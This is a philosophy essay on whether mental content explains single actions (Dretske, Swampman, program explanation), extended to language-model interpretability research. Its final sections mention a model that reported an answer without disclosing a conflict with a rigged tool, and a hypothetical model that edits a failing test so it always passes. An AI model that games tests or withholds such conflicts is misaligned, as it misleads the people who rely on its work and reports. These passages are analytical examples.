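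Mistakes are also a problem for the repair. Richardson's cat Zoey comes running when she hears food falling into her dish, and he imagines that the sound of pouring marbles can set off the same internal state. Suppose that as a kitten she often heard both sounds before either had anything to do with her meals. The state on standby would then have the function of indicating food *or* marbles being poured. Once running to the dish brings her food, the state may come to represent only food, so that marbles can fool her. This narrower meaning is the one we would mention to explain why she runs, but she acquired it through the learning that made her run, so Baker's circle returns for this meaning.

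### Information and coincidence

In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) agree that Dretske picked the wrong structuring causes, and they propose a replacement. They first argue that if facts about meaning are structuring causes, Dretske must distinguish meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive.

One rat might learn to press a lever when a light is on, and another to pull a chain. If the meaning of each rat's state explains why one presses and the other pulls, the two states must differ in meaning, even though we would naturally say that both mean "the light is on". The definition that mentions the particular movement M has the same consequence, because C would count as representing the light in one way for pressing and in another for pulling.

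Dretske could reply that the same meaning contributes to both explanations and the different rewards account for the different movements. The meaning would then explain why C, rather than some other state such as one that indicates a noise, controls the movement. But explaining this does not seem to require meaning. C carried information about the light on the first day of training, before it had the function of indicating anything, and this set it apart from the state that indicated a noise. Hofmann and Schulte likewise argue that facts about information are better candidates for structuring causes than facts about meaning, even when we divide meanings very finely. On Dretske's theory, information is part of what gives a state its meaning, but the two are distinct.

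They then argue that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning that certain conditions occurred together, and not facts about information either. On Dretske's strict definition, C indicates that the light is on only if the probability that it is on, given C, is one. Suppose that a camera flash would also have put the rat into C, but nobody took a photograph during training. Then C did not strictly indicate that the light was on. In all forty trials, though, C occurred only when the light was on. Food therefore strengthened the link just as it would have if C had been a perfect indicator, because a photograph that nobody took could not affect the rat's brain.

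Dretske could count the absence of cameras among the background conditions that his definition holds fixed. But the more conditions he adds, the closer "C indicated the light" comes to meaning "C occurred only when the light was on".

Information may still matter indirectly. Suppose the light is on in some of the forty trials and off in others, and a state unconnected to the light is active at random half the time. The chance that this state matches the light in every trial is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, whereas a state that the eyes control could easily match it every time. C's connection with the light therefore explains why the two kept occurring together, and so helps to explain the wiring. This preserves much of Dretske's account of learning, but it gives no role to C's meaning.

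### What reaches the brain

Kim objects that neuroscience can supply structuring explanations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle that often lies behind such worries, that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. New connections between nerve cells are physical effects, but the principle gives us no reason to leave the light out of their explanation, though Kim's objection may seem to exclude it along with the rat's reasons. The lamp, the lever and the food are physical too, and they come earlier in the same chain of causes as the changes in the nerve cells.

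Meaning is harder to combine with a neural explanation of behavior. Ludwig thinks that reasons and neuroscience can both explain behavior if reasons depend systematically on the nervous system, as the solidity of his desk depends on its microstructure. But on Dretske's theory, a state's meaning depends on its history, and two rats with different histories could have exactly similar brains. Examining a rat's brain would therefore not settle what C means, though examining a desk's microstructure can settle whether the desk is solid. Unlike the lamp, meaning also does not come earlier in the causal chain, because C has its meaning only once the link to M exists.

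The encyclopedia's doubt about Lilian, that even during learning her brain states respond only to one another's local features, can be put more exactly for the rat. Let S be all the signals that reach the brain of a particular rat during training, L the arrangement by which food comes only if the rat presses while the light is on, and W the resulting wiring. Then:

P(W | S, L) = P(W | S)

Given the signals, the arrangement in the cage makes no further difference to the rat's wiring. In principle, an experimenter could use electrodes to send the same signals to an identical rat in a dark, empty box, and that rat would end up with the same wiring.

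The encyclopedia suggests that Dretske might answer by appealing to counterfactual dependence, meaning here that the wiring would have been different if conditions outside the brain had been. This is true of the rat in the cage. If food had followed presses only in the dark, different signals would have reached its brain, and C would not have become a cause of pressing. The rat with electrodes got the same wiring from another cause, but this does not mean that the lamp and the food had no effect on the rat in the cage.

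According to the encyclopedia, Dretske's view would then succeed or fail along with counterfactual theories of causal relevance. The risk seems small for C's connection with the light, because an experimenter could test whether that connection matters. She could cover the rat's eyes during training and leave the lamp, the lever and the food as they were. C would no longer occur with the light, and food would not link C to pressing.

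Counterfactuals give Dretske less help in showing that C's meaning explains what the rat does. On his theory, C would not now make the rat press if it had not come to represent the light. But the hollow on the beach would not be there if it were not a footprint, and being a footprint did not produce the hollow. An experimenter also could not test C's meaning as she tested its connection with the light. She would have to change what C means without changing the rat's training, and on Dretske's theory the training determines what C means.

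## Can meaning matter at the moment of acting, or to an agent with no past?

Several philosophers have tried to show how a person's reasons bear on a single act while the person is performing it. If one of them is right, meaning can affect what a person does without working indirectly through training, as it does in Dretske's account. A hard test for all these accounts is an imaginary person who has just come into existence and seems to act for reasons without having learned anything.

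### Hailing a cab

Horgan, who complained that Dretske left single acts unexplained, had already published his own account, "Mental Quausation" (1989). The invented word combines "causation" with the Latin *qua*, meaning "as". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea is that a property of a cause is relevant to a particular property of the effect, not to the effect as a whole. For example, the shape of a paperweight explains the shape of the mark it leaves on a cushion, while its weight presumably explains the mark's depth.

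The same idea can apply to a woman who hails a cab. Physical properties of her brain explain exactly how she does it, such as how high she raises her arm. Her beliefs explain why she is hailing a cab at all. Horgan understood this kind of relevance in terms of what would have happened if things had been different. If she had thought the car was private, she would have kept her arm down. If her brain had held the same belief in a slightly different physical form, she would still have hailed the cab, though perhaps with a different wave. Both claims are about this one act, not about how she learned about cabs.

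The encyclopedia raises the worry that the hailing now has two causes. Her belief produces it directly, and her brain produces an arm movement that, in the circumstances, amounts to hailing a cab. Defenders of this approach reply that the duplication is harmless because the two causes are not independent, unlike two gunmen who happen to fire at the same victim. This reply is good if the content of her belief depends only on her brain, but weaker if the content also depends on her past, because then her brain could be the same while she believed something else, or nothing.

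Berent Enç's 1995 paper "Units of Behavior" offers a way for content that depends on things outside the head to help explain behavior. In the encyclopedia's example, Lilian reaches for a glass because she believes it contains water. We can describe her action as moving her arm forward or, in terms of its surroundings, as trying to get water. The physical properties of her belief explain the arm movement, and because the belief is about water, the movement is an attempt to get water.

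Critics suspect that this explanation works only because Enç has described the effect in terms of its cause. If we call a window "Hoboken-broken" when a brick from Hoboken broke it, the brick's origin explains why the window is Hoboken-broken, but it played no part in breaking the window. Horgan's question about what would have happened helps to separate the two cases. A brick from Trenton would have broken the window too, whereas Lilian would have left the glass alone if she had thought it held paint. But her brain would also have been different if she had thought that. If we change only the distant facts that make her belief a belief about water, her arm moves just as before, and Enç's case again looks like the case of the brick.

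### A cracked flask

Frank Jackson co-wrote the "no work" argument that fragility causes nothing. He and Philip Pettit also developed an account of how a property can explain an effect without causing it. *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007) calls Pettit's version a "distinctive and influential solution" to the problem of how minds make a difference to the world.

Jackson and Pettit give the example of a closed flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. At the moment of cracking, a particular molecule hits a weak point in the glass hard enough to break it. The boiling is not a second blow, but it meant that some molecule was almost certain to strike hard enough. If this one had missed, another would have broken the glass. Jackson and Pettit compare this to the way a computer program ensures that electrical events in the machine will produce a certain result. A belief might similarly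 ensure that the believer is in some brain state or other that will move the body in a suitable way.

This account applies to single events, since a flask cracks only once. It also shows that the flask would have cracked even if the molecules had moved a little differently, which a complete record of the molecules would not make obvious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson and Pettit distinguish the *efficacy* of physical properties from the mere *relevance* of mental ones. Some readers will object that relevance without efficacy leaves the mind with no influence at all.

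That complaint seems too strong to me only if one expects an explanation to name what directly produces the effect, and the cracked flask is a reason not to expect this.

### Beliefs that are not in the brain

Horgan, Enç, and Jackson and Pettit all allow that a belief may be a state of the brain, and they ask how its content could matter as well as its chemistry. Baker (1995), in *Explaining Attitudes*, rejects that starting point and proposes practical realism instead. According to *Belief without reification* (1995), a chapter of the same book, a belief is "a global state of a whole person", not of any part of the person, such as the brain. *In Defense of the Standard View* (Von Eckardt and Poland, 2000) summarizes her criterion: a person has a belief if and only if certain counterfactuals are true of that person.

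If Lilian believes that the local shop shuts at five, she would hurry if she needed milk at half past four, say "five" if a neighbor asked when it shut, and be surprised to find it open at ten past. Being in debt is a similar sort of condition. A company can be in debt without any of its desks or filing cabinets being in debt, and the debt is not an object that someone could find by searching the building.

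Beliefs can still explain single acts on this view. Lilian hurried this afternoon because she thought the shop was about to shut, and she would have strolled if she had thought it was open until nine. In *How beliefs explain* (1995), Baker argues that even if beliefs were brain states, that would not be why they explain what people do. She points out that people want causal explanations of things like the growth of the deficit, and thinks it is a mistake to start with a metaphysics that rules them out. According to the encyclopedia, she would rather give up the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause than explanations that work. She may not have to choose, since nobody thinks that an economist's account of the deficit conflicts with physics.

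Saying that Lilian hurried because she believed the shop shuts at five connects her hurrying with what she would say to the neighbor and what would surprise her, since the belief involves these too. It also rules out that she was running from a dog. This is a reply to the objection that Baker's explanations are nearly empty, like explaining sleep by opium's "dormitive virtue". The objection arises because the belief partly consists in being someone who would hurry.

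Baker has a harder time explaining *how* beliefs make a difference. According to the encyclopedia, an appeal to successful explanations shows at best *that* mental properties are causally relevant. Something must make it true that Lilian would hurry, and her brain is the obvious candidate. Von Eckardt and Poland defend the view that beliefs are brain states against Baker's objections. Baker (2001) later replied to her critics, including Dretske, in *Practical realism defended*.

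### Forged bills and the road to the Pacific

Dretske argued in 1990 that a brain state without its meaning would have had the same effects. Colin Allen replied in 1995 that this may be true of any one state without being true of all of them together. Lalor reports Allen's example of money. A forged twenty-dollar bill buys as much as a real one. But if the police did not stop most forgers, shopkeepers would presumably stop accepting twenty-dollar bills, and the real ones would become useless too. So a bill can buy something only if most bills are genuine.

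Similarly, the rat's habit can survive an occasional misleading reflection, but it would fade if its state C never occurred with the light. The connection between C and the light helps to maintain the rat's wiring long after the first training. This account improves on one that mentions only the first training, but it has two limits. First, the wiring is maintained because C usually occurs with the light, which is not the same as C's meaning that the light is on. Second, whether the bill in a customer's hand is genuine still makes no difference to this purchase, provided that most other bills are genuine.

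Lalor thinks Allen conceded too much in allowing that no single state needs its meaning. In his view, this seems plausible only if we think of behavior as a brief bodily movement. In his example, Theo, who lives in Missouri, decides to drive to the Pacific. On another planet, a man with an exactly similar brain sets out for an ocean that people there also call "the Pacific". Theo's Route 66 takes him through Oklahoma and New Mexico to southern California, while the other man's "Route 66" leads up into a place called "Colorado". Their brains matched when they left home, but they end up doing quite different things.

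Theo constantly adjusts his driving. He feels how far he has turned the wheel, and if he wonders whether he took the right exit, he checks the next sign. He could also have used a map, asked passers-by, or steered by the sun. Lalor argues that Theo would be heading for the Pacific in all these cases, and that this explains what he does better than any description of his brain. If so, the meaning of his intention would affect what he does throughout the drive, and every such intention would need its meaning to have its effect.

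The two drivers help Lalor less than they appear to. Imagine that the night before Theo leaves, somebody carries him to the other planet in his sleep. In the morning he still intends to see our Pacific, since he has never heard of any other. But he follows the local signs, turns up into "Colorado", and arrives at the wrong ocean. He has the first driver's intention but makes the second driver's journey, so the two journeys differed because of the roads, not because of what the drivers' intentions were about. Lalor's point about the many possible routes survives this objection, because "He is heading for the Pacific" does explain why Theo would have got there by another road if the first had been closed. To that extent Lalor's account resembles the one about the flask, in which the boiling would have cracked the glass by one molecule or another.

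Figdor's 2003 proposal is the closest to Dretske's. She argues that his view of behavior as a process can be extended to mental states, so that their content plays a role each time one of them causes a movement. One way to apply this to the rat is to treat its belief at noon as the process of the light producing C, not just C. The light would then be part of the belief, and what the belief is about would be present when the rat presses.

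The light is still a cause of the press even though C screens it off, so screening off is no objection to this version. False beliefs are more of a problem. When a reflection puts the rat into C, the rat is mistaken about a light, but there is no light for the process to include. Beliefs about next week raise the same difficulty, because next week's events cannot be part of a process happening now.

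### The man from the swamp

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described what is now the standard example of an agent with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognize Davidson's friends, goes home, and appears to work on a philosophy article. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. It can't recognize the friends because it has never met them, and it means nothing by its words because it never learned them in contact with the things they stand for.

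Dretske reached a similar conclusion from his own theory. In his 1990 paper, as Lalor recounts, he swats at a fly and says "Shoo". A copy of him that had miraculously appeared a moment earlier could move its arm in the same way, but it would not be shooing the fly, because shooing requires the right history. For the same reason, Dretske has to deny that the five-minute-old person in Ludwig's example acts for reasons.

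Most people would probably describe these cases differently. If they saw Swampman fill a glass at the tap and drink it, they would say he was thirsty and knew where to find water. I suspect many would still say so after learning that a lightning strike had created him.

Lalor agrees with them about the fly. Once the copy's eyes have locked on to the fly, its hand goes whichever way the fly goes. He thinks this is enough for the copy's state to be about the fly, even if the copy has never encountered one. A security camera that turns to follow a burglar does something similar, but few people would say it has reasons. The copy is more convincing than the camera because of everything else it would do, such as close the window to keep more flies out.

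### Counterfeit coins

Dretske's comparison of real and counterfeit coins suggests how he could explain why Swampman looks so much like an agent. A good counterfeit works in a vending machine as well as a real quarter does. But the machine supplies drinks in return for discs of this size and weight because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, such discs are almost always quarters, and the makers took advantage of this. If the mint changed the size of the quarter, the makers would have to change their machines. The value of quarters therefore helps to explain how the machine works, even though the machine cannot detect that value.

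A counterfeit coin has no such value. It gets the customer a drink, but nobody who knew it was counterfeit would say the customer had paid. Dretske can say the same of Swampman. His internal states have the physical features that beliefs have in other people, so they produce the same movements, and onlookers naturally take them for beliefs. The comparison establishes that two things can have the same effects when only one has the status we would ordinarily mention in explaining those effects.

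But Swampman differs from a counterfeit coin. The coin works because somebody built the machine for real quarters, so the value of real money still explains why the coin gets a drink. Swampman is like a machine and a coin that a storm happened to assemble out of scrap. The only structuring cause of his internal state making him reach for the tap is a bolt of lightning, which doesn't explain why reaching for the tap was sensible.

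In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske also imagined an accidental copy of his car. If a needle on the copy's dashboard does not move with the level of fuel in the tank, we can't call it a broken gauge, because nothing ever gave it the job of showing how much fuel there is. By the same reasoning, Swampman can't be mistaken about anything. This is harder to accept about Swampman than about the needle. If Swampman bites into a wax apple, pulls a face and looks around for another apple, it is very natural to say he thought the first one was real.

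### Does the example beg the question?

A defender of Dretske might object that these examples assume what they are supposed to prove. Anyone who says that a person without a history acts for reasons is already assuming that a state can have content without a history, which Dretske denies.

The first of Ludwig's two answers is to change the example. Some philosophers think, as Davidson did, that thought requires a history of causal contact with one's surroundings, so Ludwig lets them replace the five minutes with thirty years. He only needs a person who did not acquire the relevant dispositions by having internal states recruited to cause movements. Swampman lacks both causal contact and this kind of learning, whereas a man who has lived among taps and glasses for thirty years has had plenty of contact with water. If he reaches for a glass because of a disposition that no reward ever shaped,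 Davidson's reason for denying him thoughts no longer applies, but Dretske's does. This case is also less fantastic, since it is easy to believe that people have some dispositions they never had to learn.

Ludwig's other answer is that the example makes sense to us, which he takes as prima facie evidence that content does not require the history Dretske describes. He finds further support in how easily we can imagine explaining such a person's actions by reasons.

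How much this proves depends on whether "belief" works like "sunburn". Suppose a man has red, peeling skin and winces when his shirt rubs against it. We say he winces because he has sunburn. If we find out that the lightning made him five minutes ago, we have to withdraw the word, since sunburn comes from the sun, but we still explain the wince by the damage to his skin. If "belief" works the same way, we should feel some pressure to withdraw it too when we learn that the man has no past. Most of us don't seem to feel much, at least about simple beliefs such as that there is water in the glass, and this counts in Ludwig's favor.

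It does not settle the matter, because Dretske can say that people who keep using the word have quietly begun to use it for whatever plays the same part in producing movement. We do feel the pressure with some other beliefs. If Swampman says he remembers his wedding, we correct him, and it is doubtful that he can even think of the woman Davidson married.

### Which accounts need a history?

The accounts give different verdicts on a newly formed duplicate:

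| Account | What makes the reason relevant to this act | Does the duplicate act for reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Past learning linked the state to the movement | No |
| Lalor | Skills and feedback connect the agent to the thing the state is about | Yes, at least about things in front of him |
| Baker | Certain counterfactuals are true of the person | Probably, if they do not themselves mention the past |
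| Horgan | The act depends on what the agent believes | Only if his states have content |
| Enç | The belief makes the movement an attempt to get something | Only if his states have content |
| Jackson and Pettit | The belief ensures that some suitable brain state is present | Only if his states have content |
| Allen | Most states of the kind have their meaning | Only if his states have content |
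| Figdor | The mental state may be a process that includes more than the brain state | Depends on whether the process includes learning |

Baker's entry needs its qualification because the same behavior can be described in different ways. Swampman would smile and hold out his hand if he met Davidson's oldest friend, but he would not be *greeting an old friend*, since he doesn't have one.

The accounts of Horgan, Enç, and Jackson and Pettit explain how content matters to an act once a state has content, but they leave open where the content comes from. Someone could accept Horgan's account of why the woman's belief matters when she hails the cab and also hold that only a creature with a past can have beliefs. The woman would then act for a reason and her duplicate would not, but her present belief would still explain her act. She would need a history to have that belief, much as a woman must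 have served to be a veteran and get the discount.

Even if Dretske is right that Swampman has no reasons, it does not follow that people who ask for someone's reasons are asking about the past. If he is wrong, learning may still be how nearly all actual people acquired the beliefs they act on.

Dretske's verdict also becomes stranger as Swampman gets older. In his first week at Davidson's office, he finds that the coffee machine works only if he kicks it. Kicking it gets him coffee, so the sight of the machine soon makes him kick it. On Dretske's theory, he now has a belief about the machine and kicks it for a reason, but he still has no reason for walking down the corridor to get there, because he could already do that when he came out of the swamp.

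## Can one output of a trained network be explained without its training?

Swampman is imaginary, but anyone can make an exact copy of a trained neural network by copying a file. The copy responds to every input as the original does. Unlike Swampman, it has a past of sorts, because its numbers come from the original's training, but nobody needs to know about that training to run it. Engineers can also read every number that affects what a network does, whereas physiologists can't measure everything that affects what a rat does. We can therefore ask precisely how much of a single act a network's present state explains.

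### How a language model produces one token

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the network responds to an input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, describes how a model processes a prompt, the text it is given to continue. For each token of the prompt, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another using the weights. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a fixed table of weights to score every token in its vocabulary.

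A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score sᵢ, then:

P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose the prompt is "Would you like a cup of" and the vocabulary contains only two tokens:

| Token | Score | e^score | Probability | Draws that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.82 | 0 to 0.82 |
| coffee | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.18 | 0.82 to 1 |

The computer now draws a random number between 0 and 1. It draws 0.90, so the output is "coffee", although "tea" was more than four times as probable.

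Let X be the prompt, W the weights, U the draw and Y the output. If the program that runs the network stays the same, then:

Y = f(X, W, U)

Anyone who knows the prompt, the weights and the random draw used to pick the output can calculate that it will be "coffee" without having seen any of the training texts. Training affects the output only through the weights, so given the weights, the training history adds no information about the output, just as the rat's history adds none given its wiring.

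The model produced "coffee" rather than "tea" partly because of the random draw, since a draw of 0.50 would have produced "tea". In this respect the network is easier to explain than a rat that presses four times out of five for no reason anyone can find. But the draw has nothing to do with drinks, and a different gap between the two words' scores could also have changed the output. The score for "tea" was 1.5 higher than the score for "coffee". If the gap had been more than about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), "tea" would have had a probability above 0.90, and the same draw would have selected it. Training on more texts in which people offer each other tea might have widened the gap that much. So the training helped cause this output, which also depended on chance.

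### Where Dretske's terms fit badly

Dretske's distinction carries over fairly easily:

| | Trained rat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Triggering cause** | The light comes on | Someone enters a prompt |
| **Structuring cause** | Food follows certain presses | Training adjusts the weights |
| **Resulting structure** | The wiring of the brain | The weights |
| **What comes out** | A press of the lever | A token |

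The prompt is a much more specific trigger than the light, as is a hand moving a computer mouse. But a different model might still produce a different token from the same prompt, and the difference in training would explain why.

It is harder to find anything in a network that corresponds to recruitment. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in passages of text. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Developers usually add later stages that reward whole responses, which is more like giving a rat food. In both kinds of training, though, a passage about tea can change weights that the model also uses to answer questions about Texas. The experimenter could point to the forty trials that taught the rat to press the lever,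 but no part of a model's training affects only whether it outputs "coffee".

Dretske's account also requires a state, C, that already indicates the light before training connects it to the paw. A network usually starts with random weights, so training has to produce useful indicators and connect them to outputs at the same time. There may also be no single state to connect. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) discusses the philosopher Martin Davies's objection that networks of this kind represent things by patterns that are spread over many units and vary with context. The phrases "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns, which may have no part in common. If so, nothing in the network could play the role of C for coffee.

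Rupert's version of Dretske's theory suits networks better. He holds that a state that tracks something becomes a mental representation if it meets three conditions. It must belong to a system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behavior. It must help guide that behavior partly because of what it tracks. And its role must depend on a kind of processing distinctive of cognition, such as backpropagation. He suggests that the reinforcement learning in Dretske's theory could be seen as another such process.

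On this account, backpropagation can play the role that food plays for the rat, but it is not enough by itself to make a state a representation. A small network trained by backpropagation to forecast a town's electricity demand, for example, may not belong to anything whose behavior we would call intelligent. Rupert also doesn't tie a state to one movement. Cells in the visual system that respond to edges help us see a table, which we may then use to hold a cup or bar a door. Backpropagation normally stops before anyone uses the network, so if it is what makes a state a representation, calling the state a representation tells us something about the network's past.

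### From Dallas to Austin

A full record of how a model calculated one token would contain billions of multiplications, and nobody would learn much from reading it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to explain a network's behavior by identifying the internal mechanisms behind it. In one of the most detailed, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it produced "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorized the answer.

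Single units in such a model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million units called *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable. The researchers named each feature they used by looking at passages that activate it. They then drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active features affected one another and the output on this one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.

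In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that favor naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together raised the score of "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favor naming a capital, the model's answer was not a capital. They also found the features for California by running the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model produced "Sacramento".

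Researchers can replace one part of a network's state with the state it would have on another input and see how the output changes, a general technique that *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) calls an interchange intervention. The original state counts as a cause by Woodward's test, since changing it on this occasion changed the output. The intervention also answers a contrastive question. The model produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because its Texas features were active and its California features were not.

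This explanation accounts for one output by what was happening when the model produced it, without mentioning training. Dretske's critics found this kind of explanation missing from his theory. So we can explain at least some single outputs without referring to the model's training.

### How often this works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also did not explain the model's attention, the part of the calculation that moves information from one token's list of numbers to another's. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention to the graphs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the descriptions of what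 the features do, which people had written by hand.

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the output. Replacing this pattern with the one for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

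They tried the same kind of swap on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. It produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures are not comparable with the earlier figure of a quarter, because the researchers chose prompts whose intermediate step they already knew. They also considered whether the "spider" pattern might contain some of the pattern for "8". If it did, swapping the intermediate step should work at the same depth in the network as swapping the answer, but in Sonnet 4.5 it took effect earlier in the network.

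Another experiment in the study bears on Davies's objection. The researchers replaced the pattern for France with the pattern for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. So different contexts can sometimes share a common element. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. But such an element is not much like the rat's C, because it contributes to many different outputs and training did not reserve it for any of them.

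A state can also be present without affecting the output. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When the prompt asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the prompt asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern for "Spanish" had been present in both cases before the swap. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this difference to the one between planning a shopping trip, which we can describe, and adjusting our posture, which we do without noticing. For Dretske's question, this means that showing that a state explains the output requires an intervention, not just finding that the state indicates the language.

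Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal states in ordinary English. The descriptions are easy to read but often wrong in their details, so the researchers checked them by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, the correct answer, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier result influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

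An explanation of how a model performs a task can be much less informative about a single output. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied prompts roughly like "Sara and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", which GPT-2, a small model, should complete with the name that appears only once. Other researchers had identified *circuits*, small parts of the model that seem to perform this task. With the rest of the model neutralized in one common way, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong.

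A circuit that always gave the right name would match all of the model's correct answers and none of its errors. So a circuit can explain how the model usually succeeds and still leave out whatever made it choose the wrong name on a particular prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restored some of the parts that one circuit had omitted, the circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the model's errors on a new set of prompts, up from 14.2 percent, and lost very little of its agreement on correct answers. The complaint that an explanation covers a general pattern but not the single case therefore applies as much to an incomplete account of how a network works now as to explanations that cite its training.

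*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed to make its individual neurons easier to interpret. The researchers looked for circuits that would reproduce the model's behavior on single prompts. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons scored at least 0.95 on their measure of how well a circuit matches the full model, and the median was 12 neurons. This suggests that ordinary models are hard to explain partly because of how they are built, and not because of any general obstacle to explaining one output.

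### Why the features are there and what they are for

The graph for the Dallas prompt explains how the Texas features helped produce "Austin", but not why the model has those features or why they make "Austin" more likely when the prompt asks for a capital. Developers do not put such features in by hand. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their survey treats circuits, the way mechanisms develop during training, and the influence of particular training data as separate topics, which matches the difference between asking how a structure works and where it came from.

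The graph sometimes leaves out what we most want to know. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that researchers had trained to favor odd habits, including recommending chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph showed that features for ordinary cooking, such as those for herbs, directly raised the score of "chocolate", but it didn't show why. They had this effect because training had rewarded the model for mentioning chocolate.

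A graph also does not show what a feature is for. Lindsey and colleagues call some features "Texas" because passages about Texas activate them, which is evidence of something like indication. One responds to passages about law and government in Texas. Suppose it also became active on a passage about the government of Oklahoma. The graph could show how this affected the output, but not whether the feature was misrepresenting Oklahoma as Texas or simply responding to the governments of both states. Dretske would settle this by asking what training had selected the feature to indicate. Someone who wanted to avoid history could look instead at how the rest of the network uses the feature now. If it always leads to answers about Texas, that would be some reason to call its response to Oklahoma a mistake. This alternative is reasonable, but it gives up Dretske's view that a state gets its function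 from its past.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both kinds of explanation to study why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. They found that internal states associated with the foreign language were active long before the reply began, and often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested that language. This helped explain the individual replies, but not why an English prompt would put the model into such a state. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

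## When does explaining one output require the training history?

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The model leaves the program alone and edits the test so that it always passes. The programmer could ask several questions about this edit, and only some of them are about the model's training.

### Three questions about one edit

A user might ask why a model produced a particular edit in reply to her prompt. The prompt, the weights and the random draws together determine the edit, and a researcher who traced the model's internal features might be able to show her which ones mattered. Lewis would also accept the training as an answer, because it is part of the edit's causal history, but she can get a good answer without it.

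Or perhaps a colleague's model repaired the program in response to the same prompt, and she wants to know why hers did not. The models acted differently because their weights differ, but a list of billions of differing numbers would not help her much. She probably wants to know what the developers did differently, and if so, the answer has to mention training. By Woodward's test, which requires no theory of meaning, the training is a cause of the edit if changing the training would have changed how the model responded.

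She might also ask what the edit was for. Its purpose could have been to make the test pass, whatever the program did, or to correct a mistaken test. Dretske held that internal states get their functions from learning. If we extend his approach to outputs, the edit's purpose is whichever effect of such edits led training to reinforce them, so we can't identify it without the training history. Someone who thinks that purposes depend on how an agent is organized now, as Baker's emphasis on counterfactuals suggests, would instead run an experiment, such as giving the model some programs with correct tests and some with mistaken ones. If the model edits any test that a program fails, whether or not the test is correct, the original edit's purpose was to make the test pass.

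These approaches can disagree. Suppose people rewarded the model's neat edits during training, and every neat edit also happened to make a test pass. After training, the model produces ugly edits as readily as neat ones, as long as the test passes. On the historical view, its edits are for neatness, so the ugly ones are mistakes. On the other view, they are for passing tests, which is also what an engineer would need to know to predict the next edit. The historical view seems less plausible here, although it explains how the model came to be like this, which the other view does not.

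### From rates to a single case

Researchers can test whether training matters by training two models differently and counting how often each produces a certain output. This gives two rates, but the programmer asked about one edit. Courts have the same difficulty when someone with a disease sues the maker of a product. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a 2004 California case about breast implants and cancer. The court required evidence that implants at least doubled the risk of cancer before accepting that they had caused a particular woman's cancer.

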